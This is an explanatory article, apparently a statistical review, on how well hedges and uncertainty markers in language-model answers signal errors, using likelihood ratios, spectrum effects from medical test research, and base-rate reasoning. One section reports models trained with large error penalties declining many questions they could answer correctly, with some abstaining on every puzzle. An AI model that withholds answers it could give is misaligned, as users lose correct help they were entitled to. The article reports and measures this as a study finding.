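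Discrimination seems to have improved in this experiment. The correlation between the model's stated confidence and how often it got a question right over repeated attempts rose from 0.18 to 0.52. Lowering every score by the same amount would not have changed the correlation.

It is less clear whether the model's wording became more hedged. The paper describes a language-model judge that sorted errors by whether the reasoning sounded confident or doubtful. In the published results, 92.4% of errors were confident before training and 34.9% after. But these figures exactly match the shares of errors with a confidence score above 0.5, so they seem to come from the scores and are not evidence about wording.

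### When large penalties make a model too cautious

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models to abstain with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a fixed penalty. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty and tested the copies on 2,538 hard competition math problems. The second column below uses the same formula as before, 1/(1 + penalty).

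| Penalty | Abstaining pays above an error chance of | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 17% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 9% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

With a penalty of 1, errors fell by 5.2 percentage points and correct answers by only 0.9, though part of the fall in errors came from better formatting. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 increased abstentions by 21.4 points, while errors fell by 2.5 and correct answers by 19.0. Nearly nine in ten of the extra abstentions therefore replaced a correct answer.

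The model's behavior was consistent with its reward. About 12% of the answers it gave up would have been wrong, which is below the 17% threshold for a penalty of 5 but above the 9% threshold for a penalty of 10, so these problems were worth answering only under the smaller penalty.

The likelihood ratios changed in the same direction as those for Guo and colleagues' marker. The model trained without a penalty almost never abstained, so its results can stand in for the answers that the other models withheld. By this estimate, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 cut the likelihood ratio of an abstention from about 7.2 to 2.6 and improved that of an answer from 0.49 to 0.34.

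In an earlier experiment with logic puzzles and a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle, so its abstentions carried no information. Even with a penalty of 1, it declined many puzzles it could solve. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each declined puzzle up to 64 times, until the model gave an answer, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Roughly four in five of the puzzles it had first declined ended with a correct answer.

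Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model on the math problems with the penalty included in the prompt, which would let users state the penalty they care about. The abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 percentage points for the separately trained models. They also stated penalties to 11 existing models without any extra training. On a set of medical exam questions, none of these models ever abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more to the stated penalty, so users of recent models may have some control over the operating point.

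### Matching hedges to the model's consistency

The methods above all need an answer key to decide the reward. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge without one. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured what share of the others didn't contradict a given answer. They added a phrase to the answer to match that share, such as "possible" for about 50%, "likely" for about 60%, and "certain" for anything above 90%. They fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers so that they would produce the phrases by themselves.

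The operating point depends on the list of phrases. If every phrase weaker than "certain" counts as a hedge, the model should hedge whenever agreement is 90% or lower. A developer who wanted fewer hedges could rewrite the list so that the model hedges only when agreement is below 55%.

Eikema and colleagues scored how well models' hedges matched the consistency of their answers, with 0.5 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect match. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, three models scored 0.52 to 0.53 before training, and asking them to express uncertainty raised this only to between 0.55 and 0.59. Training raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedges were part of the sentence. It also lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points in the one model whose accuracy they report.

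These scores can't be converted into likelihood ratios, because they measure agreement with the model's other answers, not with the facts. A model that names the wrong film director every time, and says it is certain, gets a perfect score for that answer. Repeated errors like this made up 59% of all errors in Julka's passage-search system, and hedges that matched consistency perfectly would miss them all. Training with an answer key penalizes an unhedged error even if the model would repeat it every time, but it can reduce such errors only if something in the question or the reasoning lets the model recognize them.

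## How the ratios change with the mix of questions

A model's likelihood ratios can change when the questions change, even if it hedges in the same way. The ratios carry over from one set of questions to another if only the proportion of wrong answers changes. They may not carry over if the new set produces different kinds of wrong or correct answers.

### Spectrum effects in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One reason they found was that studies included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. A test that distinguishes advanced cancer from perfect health may still fail on the doubtful cases a doctor sees.

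Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how this happens in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Doctors diagnose many diseases by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Every measurement has some error, so a test is most likely to misclassify people close to the cut-off. Its accuracy therefore depends on how many of these people a study includes.

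In one of their simulations, glucose-like values followed a single bell curve. With 20% of people above the cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In another, sick and healthy people formed two separate clusters, and with the same 20% above the cut-off, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%. LR+ was 17 in the first population and 98 in the second, although the disease was equally common in both.

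The ratios of real tests also vary between groups. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose LR+ was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 140 or less and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. They prefer the term "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because variation between groups is not in itself a mistake, though using one group's ratios for another is.

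### Cervical smears

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define these terms differently. They call it a spectrum effect when s or f varies with patients' characteristics, and a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios vary too. Their data cover 1,781 women who had a smear test and then a closer examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Most were attending routine screening, but 461 were at a referral clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear. In the table, f is 1 minus the published specificity, and HPV is the virus that causes cervical cancer.

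| Group | Had disease | s | f | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 5% | 70% | 6% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 40% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| HPV negative | 6% | 64% | 7% | 9.3 | 0.38 |
| HPV positive | 53% | 95% | 24% | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| Under 35 | 16% | 89% | 8% | 11.7 | 0.12 |
| 35 or over | 25% | 88% | 13% | 6.8 | 0.14 |

A doctor at the referral clinic who used the LR+ from routine screening would estimate a 95% chance of disease after a positive smear, whereas the chance calculated from the clinic's own LR+ is 79%.

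Many of these characteristics are correlated, so Elie and Coste put them into one regression. HPV status, setting and age each had an independent effect on s or f, but only HPV status and setting had a detectable effect on the likelihood ratios.

Some of the difference between settings arose because the people reading the smears normally knew each woman's history. When pathologists read the same slides without knowing her history, f at the referral clinic fell from 40% to 23%, and setting no longer had an independent effect on the ratios. People who look for hedges could be biased in the same way if they can see that a question is hard and expect the model to be unsure.

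Strictly speaking, a yes/no test can't have a spectrum effect that leaves both likelihood ratios alone. Solving the definitions of the two ratios for s and f gives:

f = (1 − LR−) / (LR+ − LR−)

s = LR+ × f

If neither ratio changes, s and f can't change either, unless both ratios are 1 and the test is worthless. One ratio can stay the same while the other changes. If a model doubles its hedging on both wrong and correct answers, LR+ stays the same and LR− improves. A finding that age affects s and f but not the ratios therefore means the study failed to detect a change in at least one ratio. In the raw figures, LR+ was 11.7 for younger women and 6.8 for older ones.

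### Why the mix matters for a language model

A language model's borderline cases are its guesses. Suppose a model is unsure when a treaty was signed and guesses 1648. It has the same grounds for doubt whether the guess is right or wrong, so it will probably hedge right and wrong guesses about equally often. If every answer to a set of questions were a guess, the likelihood ratios would then be about 1.

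A model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it as plainly as a fact. Errors based on a misleading resemblance can also come without a hedge. For instance, when Gemini 3 Flash accepted an invented drug as real, it expressed doubt less than 2% of the time.

The table below shows how much the mix of questions could change the ratios. It uses an invented model that always hedges 5% of the facts it has learned, 50% of its guesses and 5% of the misconceptions it repeats. A quarter of its guesses are right. Only the mix of 1,000 questions changes.

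| Known / guessed / misconception | Wrong | s | f | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 200 / 0 | 15% | 50% | 8% | 6.5 | 0.54 |
| 200 / 800 / 0 | 60% | 50% | 28% | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| 840 / 40 / 120 | 15% | 14% | 6% | 2.5 | 0.91 |

Harder questions weaken LR+ because more of the correct answers are lucky guesses, which raises f. Misconceptions weaken both ratios because the model rarely hedges them, which lowers s. The top and bottom rows have the same error rate but very different ratios, so someone who knows only how often a model is wrong can't tell which ratios apply.

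### One marker on five question sets

The best real example is the "uncertain" marker that Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write. For each of five question sets, they report the percentage of responses that were wrong and marked, and the percentage that were correct and marked. These must be percentages of all responses, because they add up to the overall marker rate, although the table's caption could suggest that they are percentages of the wrong answers and of the correct answers.

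On 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, 74.4% of responses were wrong, and 55.4% were both wrong and marked, so s is 55.4/74.4, or 74%. Of the 25.6% that were correct, 4.4 points were marked, so f is 17%. The same calculation for each set gives:

| Question set | Wrong | s | f | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 44% | 72% | 23% | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| Natural Questions | 59% | 67% | 42% | 1.6 | 0.57 |
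| HotpotQA | 72% | 82% | 42% | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 74% | 74% | 17% | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| MuSiQue | 93% | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 0.31 |

For the same model and marker, LR+ ranges from 1.1 to 4.3 across question sets. Chance can't explain a range that wide. The percentages are consistent with 500 questions per set. If so, the 95% intervals are 2.9 to 6.4 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.3 to 1.9 for Natural Questions, which do not overlap.

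Difficulty explains only part of the variation. On MuSiQue, where almost every answer was wrong, the model marked nearly all its answers, including 85% of the few correct ones. But HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA both require combining several facts and had almost the same error rate, yet a marker was much stronger evidence of error on 2WikiMultihopQA.

Likelihood ratios measured for the marker on 2WikiMultihopQA give badly wrong predictions on Natural Questions. Using them, we would expect 86% of marked answers and 31% of unmarked ones to be wrong, but the actual figures were 70% and 45%.

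The estimates in the MuSiQue row are the least certain. Only about 33 of the 500 answers (6.6%) were correct, and only five of those had no marker. The 95% interval for LR− runs from 0.13 to 0.77, so the absence of a marker may be anything from strong to weak evidence that an answer is correct.

The same table suggests that the untrained model's marker worked differently. On every set, the share of responses with a marker was close to the share with no final answer line (36.6% and 37.2% on HotpotQA, for example). The untrained model probably often wrote the marker in place of an answer, which would make many of the responses with a marker abstentions.

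### Questions with a missing reference

The full and shortened questions that Sadi and colleagues used show what happens to unprompted hedges when a question becomes harder to pin down. Their published percentages fit only one set of counts:

| Questions | Wrong: hedged / unhedged | Correct: hedged / unhedged | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 61 / 212 | 35 / 390 | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Underspecified | 67 / 178 | 37 / 189 | 1.7 | 0.87 |

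Removing the reference doubled the share of correct answers that were hedged, from 8.2% to 16.4%, but raised the share of wrong answers that were hedged only from 22.3% to 27.3%. Lucky guesses would produce this pattern, because a model asked about "this chief" has to guess which chief is meant, and it has as much reason to hedge when it guesses right as when it guesses wrong.

Someone looking only at predictive values would miss the change. About 64% of hedged answers were wrong in both groups, because the higher error rate on underspecified questions offset the hedge's lower likelihood ratio.

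The difference in LR+ could still be due to chance. If the answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be 1.8 to 4.0 for clear questions and 1.2 to 2.4 for underspecified ones, and the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The same data could test the idea about misconceptions. Of the 142 questions, 34 came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit popular falsehoods, and 59 came from TriviaQA. The models got 45% of the clear TruthfulQA questions wrong and 18% of the clear TriviaQA ones. The paper doesn't report hedging by source, but the released labels would show whether the models hedged their TruthfulQA errors less often than their TriviaQA errors.

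### Marking hard questions or marking wrong answers

Pooling different kinds of questions can make a worthless hedge look informative. Suppose a model hedges 10% of its answers to easy questions and 50% of its answers to hard ones, whether or not they are right:

| Questions | Wrong: hedged / all | Correct: hedged / all | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 5 / 50 | 45 / 450 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
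| 500 hard | 150 / 300 | 100 / 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All 1,000 | 155 / 350 | 145 / 650 | 2.0 | 0.72 |

The pooled LR+ of 2.0 is correct for a reader who can't tell easy questions from hard ones, because that reader can infer from a hedge that the question is probably hard. A reader who already knows the question is hard starts from a 60% chance of error, so applying the pooled ratio would count the difficulty twice. It would raise the estimate to 75%, when the chance of error is still 60%.

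Guo and colleagues' marker shows some of this. Pooling the five sets gives an LR− of 0.30, slightly better than on any single set, because an unmarked answer is also more likely to come from an easier set.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times, and all ten responses have a certainty score of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten responses score 0.

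The ten correct and ten wrong responses form 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong response. In 81 pairs, the correct response is to the first question and the wrong one is to the second, so the correct response has the higher score. In one pair, the wrong response has the higher score. The other 18 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90. For each question separately, the AUROC is 0.5.

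If a score of 0 counted as a hedge, s would be 90% and f would be 10%, giving an LR+ of 9 and an LR− of 0.11. By the usual convention, both ratios would be close to strong evidence. But the hedge couldn't help anyone pick the correct response to either question.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues then tested five models on hard math and science questions, with many responses to each. They used token-level certainty, which is calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, instead of wording. One of their four scores had an AUROC of 0.80 for pairs of responses to different questions, but only 0.58 for pairs of responses to the same question. The pooled AUROC was also 0.80, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The AUROC was higher for pairs from different questions in all 60 combinations of model, question set and type of score.

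Part of the gap came from questions that a model always or never got right. These help a score rank questions by difficulty, but none of them has both correct and wrong responses to compare. When the researchers left them out, a separate measure of how well the same score ranked questions fell from 0.74 to 0.67. The score's average AUROC within a question was 0.62, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

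Most studies of hedging can't make this comparison for a single model, because the model answers each question only once. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses the pooled AUROC as a weighted average of a within-question part and a between-question part. With one attempt per question, the within-question part has zero weight. Differences in difficulty between questions could then produce a high AUROC even if the signal doesn't separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

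Other signals do better within questions. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained a separate program to estimate whether an answer is correct. The program's AUROC was 0.726 within questions, almost as high as the pooled 0.742. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 among questions with the same difficulty score. However, that score didn't measure how hard a question was for the particular model, so some of the 0.74 may still reflect difficulty.

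Question difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the link between hedges in final answers and error. In Sadi and colleagues' data, the link was almost as strong after their regression controlled for differences between questions. Wang and colleagues' comparison of correct and wrong responses to the same question suggests the same for hedges in reasoning traces.

### When marking hard questions is enough

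A signal that only marks hard questions can still help a company choose which questions to send to an expert, a search engine or a more capable model.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues used certainty near the start of each response to decide how many responses to generate, up to 256 per question. They stopped once a question had 32 responses with a confident start. Compared with always generating 256, this cut the amount of generated text by 82% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

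Such a signal does not help a reader choose between several answers to the same question. It is also much less useful when the questions are equally hard, or when the reader can already judge their difficulty. An editor checking a quiz on obscure treaties may know that every question is hard, and so learn almost nothing from a hedge that only confirms it.

### How to measure the effect

The best protection is to draw the test questions at random from the questions the ratios will be used for. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns about samples with too many clear-cut cases. A test set of famous facts and impossible questions would have this fault because it would omit questions the model can only half answer. Pavlou and colleagues note that local referral practices can narrow the range of patients. Similarly, the questions that users report to a company's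 support staff aren't a fair sample of everything they ask.

Researchers should calculate the ratios separately for each important group of questions, such as each subject or level of difficulty. They should choose the groups in advance and use only a few, because each group needs enough hedged and plain answers.

A Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the groups but compares answers only within each one. Its numerator is the sum, across groups, of the number of hedged wrong answers times the number of plain correct ones, with each product divided by the group's size. Its denominator is the same sum for plain wrong and hedged correct answers. For Guo and colleagues' five sets, the combined odds ratio is 6.0, compared with 8.2 when all the answers go into one table, so differences between the sets inflated the pooled figure. The sets' separate odds ratios still matter, since they range from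 2.8 on Natural Questions to 14 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

Grouping by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the answer being tested. One option is the model's success rate on its other attempts at the question, but this makes the question look slightly harder for correct attempts than for wrong ones. If a model gets a question right in six of ten attempts, each correct attempt has five successes among the other nine, while each wrong attempt has six. Using other models' success rate avoids this problem but doesn't capture what is hard for this model in particular.

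When a model answers each question several times, researchers can also compare answers to the same question. They randomly choose one correct and one wrong answer from each question that has both. If only the wrong answer is hedged in 40 pairs and only the correct one in 20, the odds ratio within questions is 40/20, or 2, however much the questions differ in difficulty.

### Regression with several features

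Separate tables become impractical when subject, difficulty and question length all matter. Elie and Coste used a logistic regression in which the test result is the outcome. For hedges, it has the form:

log-odds of a hedge = b₀ + b₁ × wrong + b₂ × feature + b₃ × wrong × feature

"Wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. If the feature is "underspecified", also coded 1 or 0, Sadi and colleagues' counts give b₀ = −2.41, b₁ = 1.17, b₂ = 0.78 and b₃ = −0.51. For correct answers to underspecified questions, the log-odds are −2.41 + 0.78 = −1.63, which converts to the f of 16%. For wrong answers, adding b₁ and b₃ brings the log-odds to −0.97, which converts to the s of 27%.

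The b₃ term shows whether the feature changes how well hedges separate wrong answers from correct ones. It is negative here, so hedges were less informative on underspecified questions, but its 95% interval (−1.15 to 0.12) includes zero. Elie and Coste warn that tests of such terms have little statistical power, so a study can easily miss a real difference. Even if b₃ were zero, the likelihood ratios wouldn't be constant, because b₂ alone changes both s and f.

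They also estimated the likelihood ratios directly with two more regressions. For hedges, the first would predict the log-odds of error from the question's features, and the second would use the same features plus the hedge. Subtracting the first prediction from the second would give the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that kind of question.

Including several features in one model shows which ones matter independently of the others. In the cervical data, smoking and education seemed to affect the smear test's accuracy, but they dropped out once the model included HPV status, age and setting. Question length might drop out in the same way once the model included difficulty.

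### Checking borrowed ratios

Before using published ratios on new questions, readers can compare hedge rates without grading any answers. If s and f stay the same, the hedge rate must lie between them, whatever the error rate. The marker had an s of 74% and an f of 17% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but it appeared on 95% of MuSiQue responses, so at least one of its two likelihood ratios must be different on MuSiQue.

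Passing this check doesn't prove that the ratios apply. On Natural Questions, the marker rate was 57%, which is between 17% and 74%, but the ratios were quite different. The next step is to grade random samples of hedged and plain answers and compare their error rates with those the borrowed ratios predict. With 100 hedged answers from Natural Questions, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, small enough to detect the difference between the predicted error rate of 86% and the actual rate of 70%.

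A small local sample can also show that a signal is reversed. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each question six times and used agreement between the answers as a sign that they were correct. The AUROC was 0.72 for questions about images but 0.45 for questions about audio, where agreement was slightly more common among wrong answers. A sample of 200 graded audio questions was enough to show this reversal. On the same audio questions, agreement worked well for another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, with an AUROC of 0.72.

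## From the ratios to the chance that an answer is wrong

A likelihood ratio multiplies odds, so a reader needs starting odds, which come from the base rate of error, e. This rate should be for the reader's own kind of question and version of the model, but published error rates seldom match either.

### Estimating the base rate

The most reliable way to estimate the base rate is to grade a random sample of attempted answers from real use. Suppose a company grades 400 answers from its assistant's logs and finds 20 wrong. The estimated base rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. If a hedge has an LR+ of 2.2, a hedged answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that chance ranges from 7% to 15% across the interval for the base rate.

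The sample has to be random. Answers that users complained about are easy to collect, but they contain errors far more often than answers in general. OpenAI gives a similar warning about the flagged conversations in its GPT-6 Astra tests.

The graders also need to decide what counts as an error, because this can change the base rate as much as switching models. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a paper on AI in Korean finance, describes a field test in which people assessed 2,265 responses from a financial chatbot. They flagged 960 (42%) as errors, a category that included outdated source documents and answers that needed trimming. On closer inspection of 434 of these, 224 turned out to be hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of responses. (This assumes that there were none among the responses the assessors had passed.)

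*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports a similar gap. In real conversations with 25 models, 251 of 800 responses (31.4%) contained a hallucination, but only 157 (19.6%) conflicted with the facts. Most of the other hallucinations contradicted something the user had written. For factual errors alone, the starting rate is about 20%.

The hallucination rate in those conversations also varied by topic. It was 60% for questions about math and for questions about dates, and 42% for the next-worst topic, AI models and machine learning. An average over all topics can therefore be wrong for every topic. Suppose 80% of a company's queries are simple lookups with a 2% error rate, and 20% are calculations with a 17% error rate. The overall error rate is 5%, which is too high for the lookups and much too low for the calculations. The company should grade enough answers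 of each type to estimate separate error rates. If it also wants an overall rate, it should weight each rate by that type's share of queries.

The error rate also changes with the model version. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major factual error in 22.0% of responses from o3, 20.6% from GPT-4o, 11.6% from gpt-5-main and 4.8% from gpt-5-thinking, all older models. If the likelihood ratio were 2.2 for hedged answers and 0.85 for plain ones in both o3 and gpt-5-thinking, knowing which of the two wrote an answer would be more useful than knowing whether it hedged, because a plain answer from o3 would have a 19% chance of containing a major error and a hedged answer from gpt-5-thinking only 10%.

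### Why benchmarks are poor substitutes

Benchmark designers often choose questions because models get them wrong, so the error rate partly reflects this selection. Test conditions also affect the error rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, tracked the hallucination rate OpenAI published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. It was 4.2% in the first version of the announcement, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

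OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That variation is large relative to a base rate of only 4%. With an LR+ of 2.2, a hedged answer has a 4% chance of being wrong if the base rate is 2%, and a 9% chance if the base rate is 4.2%. OpenAI's announcement also said that its scores were the highest at any effort setting, and most users don't run a model at its best setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

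A benchmark can also contain a different mix of errors from the one that occurs in deployment. *K-FinHallu* inserted different types of hallucination into its test set in balanced amounts, but found a different mix in the deployed chatbot, and it calls the benchmark a stress test for this reason. Since models hedge some kinds of error more than others, a different mix could change the likelihood ratios as well as the base rate.

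### Post-test probabilities

The table below shows the chance that an answer is wrong for two pairs of likelihood ratios at four base rates. The pair for final answers, 2.2 and 0.85, comes from the unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues graded. The pair for reasoning traces, 1.4 and 0.17, comes from the traces that Pandey and colleagues collected.

| Base rate | Final answer: hedged | Final answer: plain | Trace: hedged | Trace: no hedge |
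|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.3% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 35% | 18% | 26% | 4.1% |
| 45% | 64% | 41% | 53% | 12% |

At a base rate of 5%, a hedge in the final answer doubles the chance of error to about 10%, so about nine in ten hedged answers are still right. An unhedged answer is wrong about 4% of the time, which is hardly any reason to trust it more. An unhedged trace cuts the chance of error to less than 1%.

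The table assumes that the ratios stay the same at each new base rate, but they may well change with the mix of questions. Only final answers at 45% (the actual rate was 44%) and traces at 20% (about 19.5%) are close to the original data. The rest are extrapolations. Guo and colleagues' "uncertain" marker had an LR+ from 1.1 to 4.3, depending on the question set. If ordinary hedges vary as much, the 35% in the table could be from 22% to 52%.

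This can mislead even a reader who has the right base rate. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection in a practice where 10% of patients with cold-like symptoms have such an infection. In a study that compared clear hospital cases with orthopaedic patients, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. In a study of the general population, they are 72% and 92%, so a positive result would mean only a 50% chance.

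### Can the hedge rate reveal the error rate?

Grading takes time, while a program can count hedges in a million answers. If s and f are known from an earlier study, it seems possible to work backwards from the hedge rate h to the error rate. The earlier formula for the hedge rate links the two:

h = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Solving for e gives:

e = (h − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator again, with the hedge instead of a model judge as the imperfect test.

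The estimated error rate is sensitive to small changes in the hedge rate, h, because the denominator, s − f, is small. With Sadi and colleagues' values, s = 0.247 and f = 0.111, it is only 0.136. Raising h by two percentage points, from 17.1% to 19.1%, therefore raises the estimate by about 15 points, from 44% to 59%.

Ordinary sampling error is enough to cause a change that large. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the estimate when s and f are known exactly:

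h × (1 − h) / [n × (s − f)²]

For 1,000 answers with a hedge rate of 17.1%, the estimated error rate has a 95% margin of 17 points either way. Grading 32 of those answers would estimate the error rate equally precisely. Because s and f are themselves estimates, including the uncertainty from the original counts (518 wrong answers and 651 correct ones) widens the margin to 23 points.

The estimator can also give impossible values. Any hedge rate below 11.1% implies a negative error rate, and any above 24.7% implies one over 100%. For a model that hedged 5% of its answers, the estimated error rate would be −45%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such results mean the values of s and f don't fit the new data. An estimate between 0% and 100% doesn't prove that they fit, though.

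The full and shortened questions in Sadi and colleagues' data make a good test, because the true error rates are known. Using the pooled s and f for each group gives:

| Questions | Hedge rate | Estimated error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 13.8% | 20% | 39% |
| Underspecified | 22.1% | 81% | 52% |

The estimates are in the right order but differ by 61 points, when the real difference was 13. The models hedged their correct answers at twice the rate when the question was underspecified, and the formula counts those extra hedges as evidence of extra errors. This happened with the same models, prompt and raters, and the mismatch could easily be worse with a different model.

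Fiedler shows that this kind of bias grows in proportion to 1/(s − f), which is about 7 here. Suppose an update makes a model add a polite hedge to one more correct answer in every hundred. At a true error rate of 5%, the estimate would rise by about 7 points even though the model makes no more errors.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator works better when s and f are far apart, but it also needs good estimates of both. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a rapid HIV test with a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Of 225 pregnant women, 5.3% tested positive, and the corrected estimate is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV.

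A safer way to use the hedge rate is to adjust an estimate from graded answers. In the PPI++ method, which Fiedler tests on automatic judges, researchers start with the error rate in a graded sample and correct it by how far the judge's verdicts on that sample differ from its verdicts on the full set. If hedges replaced the judge's verdicts, the correction would depend on the correlation between hedging and error, which is 0.18 in Sadi and colleagues' table. The method could reduce the variance by at most the square of that correlation, or about 3%. At best, 300 graded answers would then give as precise an estimate as about 310 without the correction.

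### When should a hedge change what a reader does?

A hedge can raise the chance of error without giving the reader any reason to act differently. Suppose that checking an answer costs c and always reveals an error, and that an error nobody catches costs L. If the chance of error is p, the expected loss from not checking is p × L. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

p > c / L

If a check finds only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to c / (0.8 × L).

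A hedge matters only if c/L lies between the chance of error for a plain answer and the chance for a hedged one. Below both, the threshold tells the reader to check every answer. Above both, it tells the reader to check none. Here is what that means for a check that takes five minutes, with a base rate of 5%:

| Time lost to a missed error | Threshold | Using hedges in final answers | Using hedges in traces |
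|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 20% | Check none | Check none |
| 60 minutes | 8.3% | Check hedged answers | Check none |
| 100 minutes | 5% | Check hedged answers | Check answers with hedged traces |
| 5 hours | 1.7% | Check all | Check answers with hedged traces |

Hedges in final answers are useful here when errors are a moderate nuisance. When errors are serious, an answer is safe enough to leave unchecked if its reasoning trace has no hedges, but the lack of a hedge in the final answer isn't enough.

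Even when the hedge matters, it may not save much time. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and each uncaught error takes 60 minutes to fix, the errors would take 50 hours of rework. About 118 of the answers have a hedge, and checking them takes 589 minutes. The checks catch about 12 of the errors, which saves 741 minutes of rework, so the net gain is about two and a half hours.

If each missed error wastes five hours, a reader without any warning signal should check all 1,000 answers. Skipping the 290 with unhedged traces saves about 24 hours of checking but lets through two or three errors, which waste about 13 hours. The net saving is around 11 hours, though it depends heavily on the LR− of 0.17 also holding for these answers.

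The same rule also gives the base rates at which a hedge matters. A threshold of 8.3% is odds of 1 to 11, and dividing those odds by each likelihood ratio gives the two ends of the range. The range is 4.0% to 9.7% for final answers and 6% to 35% for traces. In odds, the top of each range is LR+ / LR− times the bottom. This multiple is the diagnostic odds ratio, which is about 2.6 for final answers and 8.2 for traces. The diagnostic odds ratio therefore shows how wide the range of base rates is in which the test is useful, although it can't show which result is informative.

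### Combining two warning signals

A reader may have a hedge in the final answer and another in the trace. It is tempting to multiply 2.2 by 1.4 and conclude that the odds of error have tripled. But the correct rule is:

LR(both) = LR(answer hedge) × LR(trace hedge, among answers with a hedge)

The last term equals the ordinary LR of 1.4 only if the two signals are independent among wrong answers and among correct ones. They rarely are, because hard questions tend to produce hedges in both places.

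Suppose a model never hedges a final answer without first hedging in its trace. Learning that the trace of a hedged answer also has a hedge then adds nothing. The table compares multiplying the ratios with the true result under that assumption. (The two pairs come from different models and questions, so this is only an illustration.)

| Final answer | Trace | Ratios multiplied | If every hedged answer has a hedged trace |
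|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Hedged | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Plain | Hedged | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Plain | No hedge | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Hedged | No hedge | 0.37 | Never happens |

At a base rate of 45%, multiplying the ratios gives a 72% chance of error when both have a hedge, but the true figure is 64%. The exaggeration grows with more signals. Five related hedges with an LR+ of 2.2 each would appear to multiply the odds by 52.

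Flags from an automatic checker show the problem in real data. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier looked for hallucinations in each of four arms of an experiment, and experts audited 160 flagged items:

| Arms with a flag | Items | True hallucinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 | 26% |
| 2 | 35 | 8 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
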